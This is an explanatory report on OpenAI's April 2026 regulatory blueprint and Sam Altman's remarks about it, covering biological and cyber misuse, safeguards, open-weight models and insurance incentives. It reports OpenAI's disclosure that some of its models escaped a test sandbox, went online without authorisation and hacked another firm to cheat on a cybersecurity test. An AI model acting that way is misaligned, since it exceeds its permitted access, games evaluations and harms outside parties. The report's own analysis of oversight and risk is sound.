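# Risk and misuse safeguards in Sam Altman's April 2026 blueprint for AI regulation

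## What the April 2026 blueprint is and which risks it names

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published a thirteen-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*. It contains twenty ideas for preparing the United States, and eventually other countries, for superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI help. Bloomberg Government noted in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) that no such AI existed at the time. To make the case for acting early, OpenAI argues that leading systems have moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and it expects projects of several months to follow, according to The Decoder's summary of the paper, *Less work, equal pay*.

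"Industrial policy" usually means a government's effort to steer parts of the economy, but OpenAI uses the term broadly. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026), a hostile report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes OpenAI's list of instruments: research funding, workforce development, "market-shaping tools, and targeted regulation". OpenAI's precedents are electricity, cars and aviation. These also brought new dangers, and societies built protective systems as their use spread. Eleven of the blueprint's twenty ideas concern the economy, including a public wealth fund, a shift of taxation from wages towards capital, and trials of a four-day week. The other nine, under the heading "Building a Resilient Society", deal with misuse, loss of control and abuse of power.

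### Authorship and standing

OpenAI's policy staff and researchers developed the paper's ideas together, according to *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the OpenAI newsletter issue that announced them. Reporters mostly presented the paper as the work of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chalfant (2026), for example, wrote in Semafor, in *AI titans influencing regulation*, that Altman had published a blueprint for how government should regulate AI. Altman credited the researchers at a company event on the afternoon of the announcement, transcribed in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). One of those researchers, Adrien Ecoffet, called it a first experience of active work on a policy document and said it had taken some months.

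Altman's visible role was to promote the paper. In Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, a video interview from the same day, the journalist Mike Allen introduced it as an ambitious agenda for Washington. Altman objected that "agenda" was too strong a word. He said the paper offered ideas for a debate, some good and some bad, and that it was not up to OpenAI to decide. Several of the best-known remarks about the April blueprint come from this interview and are easily mistaken for proposals in the paper. For example, the argument against nationalising AI companies is Altman's answer to a question from Allen, not one of the paper's twenty ideas.

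The paper has no legal standing. There is no draft bill, and OpenAI makes no binding promise to adopt any of the ideas. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". To keep the discussion going, the company offered an email address for feedback, a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants (up to $100,000 in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models), and a workshop in Washington from May. On 9 June OpenAI reported more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and said it was reviewing possible grant recipients.

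Altman gave Axios a rough guess at what Washington might accept. He thought building energy supply faster had the most political support, while changes to the tax system were near the limit of what politicians would discuss. He placed audits of the most advanced systems somewhere in between, because "we don't want to overregulate" but nobody wants a large risk either. The blueprint's content deserves examination whatever the motive behind it, which critics doubted. Eryk Salvaggio called it a "policymercial".

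### The harms OpenAI names

The twenty ideas rest on three principles, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. They are to share prosperity broadly, to mitigate risks, and to "democratize access and agency". The last means that people everywhere should be able to use AI in ways that give them real influence at work, in markets and in politics.

Under the second principle, OpenAI names the risks of economic disruption, misuse "in areas like cybersecurity and biology", and the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems. (An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend.) OpenAI proposes a mix of new institutions, technical safeguards and rules, because it reasons that safety has to grow along with capability. It also asks governments for "common-sense AI regulation" that would protect children and national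 security without letting established companies capture the regulator.

In the third principle, OpenAI concedes that some systems "may need to be controlled for safety", and argues that broad participation in the economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models. People need AI that is useful and affordable, which may well be weaker. This matters for the safeguards because anyone who wants strict rules for a few models and light rules for the rest needs an argument of this kind.

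The paper lists more harms elsewhere. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) quotes a passage that adds governments or institutions using AI to undermine democratic values, and the concentration of power and wealth in few hands. Another passage mentions pressure on emotional wellbeing, including that of young people. These additional harms are why the nine ideas include corporate governance, limits on government and public input, which would make little sense as defences against hackers or pathogens.

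### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with an AI system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives examples ranging from phishing and scams to censorship and surveillance. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) divides catastrophes in much the same way. In one family of scenarios, humans use AI for a cyberattack or to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. In another, the AI itself disempowers people or harms them in large numbers.

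The two risks differ in whose intention produces the harm. When a model helps a terrorist as instructed, it is under control, and the problem is the person controlling it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case of the opposite kind, in which some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without authorisation and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, stresses that no human had directed them. Defenders detected the attack and repaired the damage, so the loss of control was limited. But checks on who may use a model would not have prevented the attack, since no malicious user was involved. Aligning a model more closely with its operator's wishes, meanwhile, does not protect against an operator who intends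 harm.

OpenAI's list of risks mentions only "bad actors misusing the technology", without saying who they are. Altman was more specific in his interview with Axios, where he spoke of terrorist groups that might use models to create novel pathogens. Coverage of the blueprint also mentions a "rogue nation", but Altman does not use that phrase in the interview. It comes from the accompanying column, Axios (2026), in which Allen and Jim VandeHei warned that a new pandemic might be the work of "some random idiot, or some rogue nation" with access to a company's model, and that the companies are aware of this. The phrase is probably attributed to Altman because it appears just before a quotation from him.

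States and insiders both appear in the April blueprint as possible abusers of AI, and the states include democratic governments that turn it on their own citizens. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's wish that "no individual or internal faction" should be able to use AI systems quietly to concentrate power. The list of possible abusers is therefore wider than one would gather from the interview, and the differences between them matter for policy. A terrorist group without its own laboratory might depend on a company's model, and the company can refuse to help. But a state with its own engineers can train a model or run somebody else's, and an employee with access to the system may be able to get around the refusals.

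### Why the companies cannot do it alone

The argument for the second half of the paper depends on the difference between two ways of releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that flag such requests) and cut off a user who keeps trying. The other way is to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then run or alter a copy, and nobody can recall it. Altman and most journalists call this "open source", though "open-weight" is more exact.

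Educated Guesswork, in a July 2026 primer on AI security, rates guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models instead. It concludes that managing this risk means addressing the downstream effects of misuse. Altman made a similar argument to Axios. He said that the frontier models are, for now, in the hands of "pretty responsible companies", which can reduce the danger themselves. But he argued that very capable open models that are good at biology are not far away, and that once they exist, neither OpenAI nor any other single company will be able to protect people from them by being cautious.

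At the company event, Altman described this as a change in how the field thinks. Early work on AI safety assumed that the world would contain very few AIs and that aligning them would be enough. With many AIs from many developers, some of the protection has to come from defences outside the AI companies, such as software that is harder to attack or systems that detect a new disease early. These defences, which limit harm even when a dangerous model is available, are called societal resilience. Altman added that OpenAI is still responsible for making its own systems safe.

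Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, thinks that the blueprint lets OpenAI off by making companies responsible for testing before release and leaving the public to deal with everything that happens afterwards. This objection is strong when the harm comes from a product that OpenAI chose to sell, but much weaker when it comes from an open-weight model that someone else published, which is the case Altman relies on.

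### The nine resilience ideas

In its newsletter OpenAI gives each idea a line, and in slightly plainer words they are:

- Safety systems for emerging risks: tools, and a market for them, that detect and prevent misuse of AI in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.
- An "AI trust stack": ways to verify what an AI system produced or did, and where content came from (its provenance), while preserving privacy.
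- Auditing regimes for frontier AI: standards, a network of outside auditors and, in future, audits before and after release for a narrow set of models that pose national security risks.
- Model containment playbooks: plans, agreed in advance, for limiting harm from a dangerous AI system that is already in the world.
- Mission-aligned corporate governance: company structures that make frontier developers answerable to the public interest.
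- Guardrails for government use of AI: legal and technical limits on what governments may do with AI, with stronger oversight.
- Mechanisms for public input: representative ways for citizens to take part in deciding how AI systems should behave.
- Incident reporting: a system through which companies tell authorities about failures, misuse and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.
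- An international network: AI institutes in many countries that share information about risks, coordinate tests and respond to crises.

The list does not include slowing or stopping development, but in September 2026 OpenAI called for shared standards that would cover when to do so.

### What Altman wants from government

Most of these ideas need a competent government. The United States already has a body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* calls it "NIST's CAISI". OpenAI wants to strengthen CAISI, and Salvaggio reports that the company also wants national security agencies to help develop audit standards.

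Allen asked Altman what the case was against nationalising OpenAI and its competitors if AI is going to be so powerful. Altman said that in a different time the government would have built this technology itself, as it had built the interstate highways and run the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, and that it was sad this was no longer realistic. His objection was practical. He argued that the United States must build superintelligence in line with its democratic values before somebody else builds it, and that a government project probably would not succeed. He wanted a "very, very deep partnership" between the companies and the state instead. When Allen suggested that no such partnership existed, Altman replied that OpenAI was trying and was already working closely with the government.

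Altman's argument depends on there being a race and on the government being incapable, but in the interview he supports the second premise with little more than an impression of "the current way the world works". The argument also fits poorly with the nine ideas, which would have the same government set audit standards, receive incident reports and help contain runaway systems. One can hold both views if supervising a technology takes less skill than building it, but supervising it still takes a lot of skill. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Chalfant that governments are so far behind in AI expertise that they often do not know what questions to ask, and concluded that they need the industry's help to regulate well. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, answered in the same article that officials should collect all the information they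 can from AI companies, but that the companies should be the subjects of regulation "rather than its author".

Crews attacks the partnership from the other direction, arguing that the entanglement of government and industry is itself the most imminent danger. He says federal money and standards favour a few large firms and give future administrations a tool for political control. He welcomes OpenAI's call for limits on how governments use AI, but would go much further and have federal agencies cut back their own use of it. His worry about political control is hard to dismiss, given that OpenAI itself lists abuse by governments among the risks. For the other risks, he proposes relying on private insurance, contracts and competition. These would work less well against a terrorist group with a downloaded model, because there would be no solvent party to insure or sue.

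## Biological misuse and defences against it

Altman's case for societal resilience rests mainly on biology. He told Axios that models would become very good at helping people do advanced biology, and that this would lead to cures but somebody would also try to misuse it. He argues that companies can guard against misuse in their own models, but not in the open-weight models that will follow. The evidence for these claims is uneven, but the need for societal resilience depends on them less than he suggests.

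### How much help models give

An attacker might copy a known biological weapon or develop a new one. Altman spoke of terrorist groups creating "novel pathogens". In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was more worried about people replicating threats that experts already know well, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The two tasks need different levels of skill, and the best experiment so far involved beginners working from known biology.

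Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers, so blocking by classifiers cannot explain the result.

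The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), so there was no sign that models helped people finish (P = 0.759). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the difference was close to significant only for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (P = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

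So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against smaller effects.

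The trial also gives some idea of why the models disappointed. People who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the view that much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also made mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice. A trained biologist might notice them, so the result does not carry over to attackers with some expertise. It also does not carry over to the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

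For newer models, the main public evidence is developers' conclusions from their own tests. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel ones.

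Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, placed Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. But Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

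None of this contradicts the trial, which used older models. CB-1 is also Anthropic's judgement, made partly out of caution, about what a model could do.

The CB-2 judgements are harder to check. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and it failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Such exercises are slow and involve few people. Anthropic also reworded the threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads to me like a higher bar. A model that significantly helps well-resourced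 attackers might have met the old threshold.

Surveys of experts add little precision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites one in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They also gave a 12% chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. In that survey, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A severe cyberattack could cause that much damage, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of an engineered pandemic.

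### What the companies can block

The companies' safeguards come in layers, which OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes. Besides refusal training, classifiers and account bans, eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* lists human reviewers, who can involve the police, and security controls on the company's infrastructure. Heidecke said OpenAI needed "near perfection" because a single successful misuse could be a disaster. Stopping 99% of harmful uses would not be enough, and neither would a failure rate of one in 100,000.

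Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The blocks also affected students and doctors with legitimate questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of what the company had been blocking was therefore presumably harmless.

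Anthropic also sells the same model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. This spares legitimate researchers much of the blocking but makes safety depend on how well Anthropic vets its customers.

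Altman's claim that companies can mitigate misuse of their own models seems roughly right, as long as they are willing to annoy many users and maintain several layers of safeguards. Training alone would be a weak defence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation than its recent model Opus 5. Classifiers and account bans can stop some of the misuse that training doesn't prevent.

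### How far behind open-weight models are

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on an index of general capability by an average of four months since January. For cyber skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months.

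None of these figures measures biology. If the lag there were also four to seven months, Altman's "not that far away" would have understated how close open-weight equivalents were. OpenAI first treated one of its models as highly capable in biology in July 2025, so open-weight equivalents would have been available by early 2026, before the interview. An open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5 would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The real lag could be longer, for example if developers leave sensitive biology out of the training data or focus mostly on coding.

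Developers of open-weight models differ widely in how they handle biological risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. Meta had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and the French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can cheaply remove the safeguards that developers build in, and users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences that forbid dangerous uses are hard to enforce.

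The makers of closed models had gaps too. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that, of seven developers, only Anthropic had reported a trial of whether its model helps people towards a biological weapon. That trial had groups of eight to ten people and tested written plans, not laboratory work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported no such trial, and neither had DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu, which publish weights. A year later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and AI leaders at Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons and calling for more safeguards. Axios's report on the letter names no signatory from a Chinese developer.

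Altman goes straight from the arrival of capable open-weight models to the need for resilience, without considering restrictions on their release. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers publish weights only after showing that they can manage the risks. This could help, but a single capable developer outside the system could undo much of the benefit.

The better argument for biological defences is that they would also work against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks by governments, so they are worth having even if Altman is wrong about open-weight models. US intelligence agencies think several governments probably have biological weapons programmes. The threat from AI mostly changes how urgent the defences are and how much to spend on them.

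### From detection to countermeasure

The April blueprint puts these defences under "safety systems for emerging risks". According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants advanced AI to help with threat modelling, red-teaming and robustness testing. It also wants tools that can quickly identify and produce medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, during an outbreak. Procurement, standards and insurance would give companies a reason to build these systems.

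Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they would need, and where somebody could stop them. One place to stop them is at the companies that make DNA to order, which can check orders before filling them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which OpenAI supports, is building software that predicts what a sequence would do, so that it can also flag designs nobody has seen before. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its defenders can learn what to fix. A team might try to get forbidden help out of a model, or a suspicious order past a screening system.

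If prevention fails, the first task is to detect the outbreak. Laboratories can use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected germ. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, proposes that AI help experts sort these sequences and combine them with clinical, agricultural and environmental data. This could save days or weeks if the data already contain warning signs, but it won't help where nobody is collecting samples.

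Doctors then need a test. AI could help scientists compare the germ with known relatives and design a diagnostic, but laboratories still have to check it on real samples and factories have to make it in quantity. Masks, cleaner indoor air and infection control can slow the spread before anyone has a drug. OpenAI thinks AI could speed up the development of these measures too, but the immediate response to an outbreak depends on how many masks are already in stock.

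AI seems likely to save the most research time in the search for vaccines and drugs, by narrowing down the candidates before anyone tests them. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests in this search and is working with OpenAI. OpenAI is also working with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder whose 100 Days Mission aims to develop vaccines against new epidemics much faster.

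But testing and production often take longer than design. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Most of the time in between went on testing and production. Trials take time because researchers have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill or suffer side effects, and a faster computer does not shorten that wait. AI might help more by picking better candidates, since a failed trial can waste months. The product then has to be manufactured and distributed, and people have to be willing to take it. OpenAI accepts this, writing that "biology is physical".

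The physical world slows attackers down too, as the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues found. But an attacker might need to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders have to supply millions of people.

### What OpenAI's June plan adds

The biological part of the April proposal was a few sentences long. By June, OpenAI had a model built for life sciences research, GPT-Rosalind, and a programme to give defenders access to it. The June plan has five parts: access for trusted defenders, faster countermeasures, early warning, better diagnostics and response, and measurement of both risks and benefits. The plan covers natural and accidental outbreaks as well as attacks.

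Trusted access is the most concrete part. OpenAI gives approved institutions stronger biological capabilities, monitors their use and can withdraw access. It rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Like Anthropic's two-tier system, trusted access depends on good vetting, but the plan gives only general criteria, such as expertise and governance, for deciding whom to trust.

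OpenAI pays for developers' access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their tools. It asks governments to fund facilities for testing and validating the results, and to support manufacturing and surge capacity. OpenAI's contribution is cheap for it to provide and brings its model into public institutions, while taxpayers would fund the factories. Spare vaccine capacity earns little between pandemics, so it is hard to see who else would pay for it. Still, the split gives some support to Salvaggio's complaint that OpenAI leaves the public to deal with the consequences of AI.

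OpenAI's plan has no budget or deadlines. It omits insurance, one of the incentives in the April blueprint. It mentions screening of DNA orders only briefly and does not ask governments to require it, although screening would work whichever model an attacker used. The plan also does not mention open-weight models by name, though they are central to Altman's argument. OpenAI writes that its work should be measured by outcomes such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures, but it gives no starting figures or targets for either.

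## Cyberattacks and a market for defences

Software fixes don't need clinical trials or factories, so AI could help defenders sooner in cybersecurity than in biology. It could help attackers just as soon, and Altman's warning about hackers was more immediate than his warning about pathogens.

### What Altman predicted

In his April interview with Axios, Altman said he suspected that the next year would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate" from cyberattacks. Allen said that AI companies often spoke of a possible "world-shaking" cyberattack in 2026, and that Altman seemed to agree. Altman replied, "I think that's totally possible."

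The forecast of significant threats runs to April 2027 and is easy to satisfy, since any serious flaw that needs a quick fix would arguably count. The remark about a world-shaking attack includes no probability, so a 2026 without such an attack would not prove it wrong. Readers can still check whether events moved in the direction Altman described and whether his remedy would have helped.

Altman reasoned that AI would become much better at finding weaknesses in software. He therefore wanted defensive AI to spread quickly through governments and companies, especially to critical infrastructure and old systems that are difficult to repair, as Lagonsin (2026) reported from the company event in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*. Altman told Axios that avoiding a major attack would take "a tremendous amount of work" by security companies, the big platforms, governments and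 the people who maintain open-source software. He made the same resilience argument about biology.

### A head start for defenders

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner did not intend. An exploit is a method of using the flaw, and a patch repairs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the developer does not yet know about. A model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders, but a defender who gets the model first can patch a flaw before any attacker notices it, which protects everyone who installs the patch.

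OpenAI gives defenders access to its models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the programme started in February. Eight days after publishing the April blueprint, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. People who verify their identity get models that refuse less often when a request could serve either attack or defence. Those who also show that they work in security can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that can, for example, look for flaws in a program without its source code. OpenAI may limit access for customers who want no record kept of their use, because it relies on monitoring to catch abuse.

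OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan also from April, gives the strategic case. OpenAI expects the lead of a few American companies to be temporary, because techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. It argues against confining strong models to "a very small number of approved partners" because attackers will not wait. On this view, the value of the head start depends on how much defenders repair before it ends. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind in cyber skills, so banks have little time to make repairs and water utilities have even less.

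OpenAI says in the plan that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models, which help them write phishing messages and malware. But early access to the best model does little to stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website. OpenAI's answer is to help ordinary users as well, and it reports that people ask ChatGPT more than 15 million times a month whether something is a scam.

### Mythos and the queue for patches

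The restrictive approach that OpenAI criticised looks a lot like Anthropic's. On 7 April, the day after the blueprint appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

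Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

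Most of the other repairs took longer. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

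The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He offered no evidence for the denial, and the results Anthropic cites from outside testers count against it. For instance, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, since outsiders could not check most of the totals.

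The number of patches is low partly because Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic says slow patching is also a cause. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteer maintainers, already swamped with poor AI-written bug reports, asked the company to slow down. Companies repairing their own code patched much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, and business customers used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 in three weeks.

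So a head start helps most when the defender owns the code, has staff to fix it and can push the update to users. It helps much less when any of these is missing, and attackers may then gain more from the same technology. By convention, the industry publishes a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A volunteer who received seven serious flaws at once and took two weeks to fix each in turn would need 98 days, so the last could become public before it was fixed. Releasing a patch also carries some risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated.

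The smallest organisations are in the worst position. In its action plan, OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities cannot operate these models themselves, and proposes to reach them through security contractors and government-supported programmes. That seems sensible, but a contractor still needs somebody to approve taking an old machine out of service to update it.

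By October the two companies' approaches had become more similar. Anthropic had expanded its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Both companies now sort users by how much they trust them, which is more practical than serving only 50 organisations but gives impostors more opportunities to apply.

### Procurement, standards and insurance

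Early access lets a company repair its systems but gives it no particular reason to pay for the work. The April blueprint relies on procurement, standards and insurance to provide that incentive, as it does in biology. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as calling the intended result "competitive safety markets", in which defences would improve as fast as the threats.

A government's procurement rules might allow it to buy software only from companies that fix serious flaws within 30 days. A standard would define a serious flaw and specify who checks the repair. Both the rules and the standard give developers a commercial reason to be secure without requiring a regulator to choose the best technology.

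Insurance puts a price on a firm's security. A hypothetical firm that faces a 4% chance each year of an attack costing $10 million has an expected loss of $400,000 a year. A defence that halves the chance also halves the expected loss, so an insurer that covers the whole loss can cut the annual premium by up to $200,000 and be no worse off on average. If the defence costs $120,000 a year, the firm can save up to $80,000 a year by buying it. The insurer needs good evidence that the defence halves the chance, which a sound standard could supply.

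This works well when attacks are independent. Suppose the insurer has 5,000 such customers, who have all bought the defence and now each face a 2% chance of a claim in a year. It should expect about 100 claims a year, worth $1 billion in total. With independent attacks the number will rarely exceed 130, so premiums of $1 billion plus a reserve of a few hundred million dollars will almost always be enough.

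Suppose instead that all 5,000 firms run the same program, and the only danger is a 2% chance each year of an attack that hits them all through it. The expected cost is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $50 billion in a year with an attack. An insurer that had collected $1 billion a year would probably go bankrupt. To stay in business, it would have to hold a very large reserve and charge customers for it, limit what it pays, or exclude such attacks from the policy. The $200,000 discount also depends on the defence halving the chance of the shared attack, and a defence that stops ordinary attacks may do nothing against a flaw in software that every firm uses.

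Real software is somewhere between these extremes, but shared flaws are common enough to matter. One vulnerability that Mythos Preview found, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let attackers impersonate a bank's website. The insurance problem also has a precedent. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck spent years in court after its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war.

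AI also makes pricing harder, because insurers learn mostly from past claims and attackers' tools now change within months. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks, while specialists and start-ups see an opportunity to cover them. Trout works for one of these companies but did the research before taking the job. Excluding AI risks is prudent for insurers, but it removes the incentive that OpenAI wants insurance to provide.

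A government could promise to cover losses above some limit, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. This would keep insurers in the market but leave taxpayers with the largest losses, so the government would want to set minimum security standards in return. That is close to the mixing of state and industry that Crews opposes. His preference for private insurance makes sense for routine attacks on individual firms, but much less for an attack on thousands at once.

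Procurement and standards don't have this weakness, because they can require faster patches whether or not anyone can insure the remaining risk. They seem the more promising part of the proposal. Even so, OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan mentions neither procurement nor insurance and relies mainly on access, monitoring and information sharing.

### What the laboratories found by September

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the signatories also saw a "defenders' window" in which AI could fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Many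 of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they also stood to benefit commercially from the letter.

Five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a more concrete reason for concern by announcing that the company's new model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

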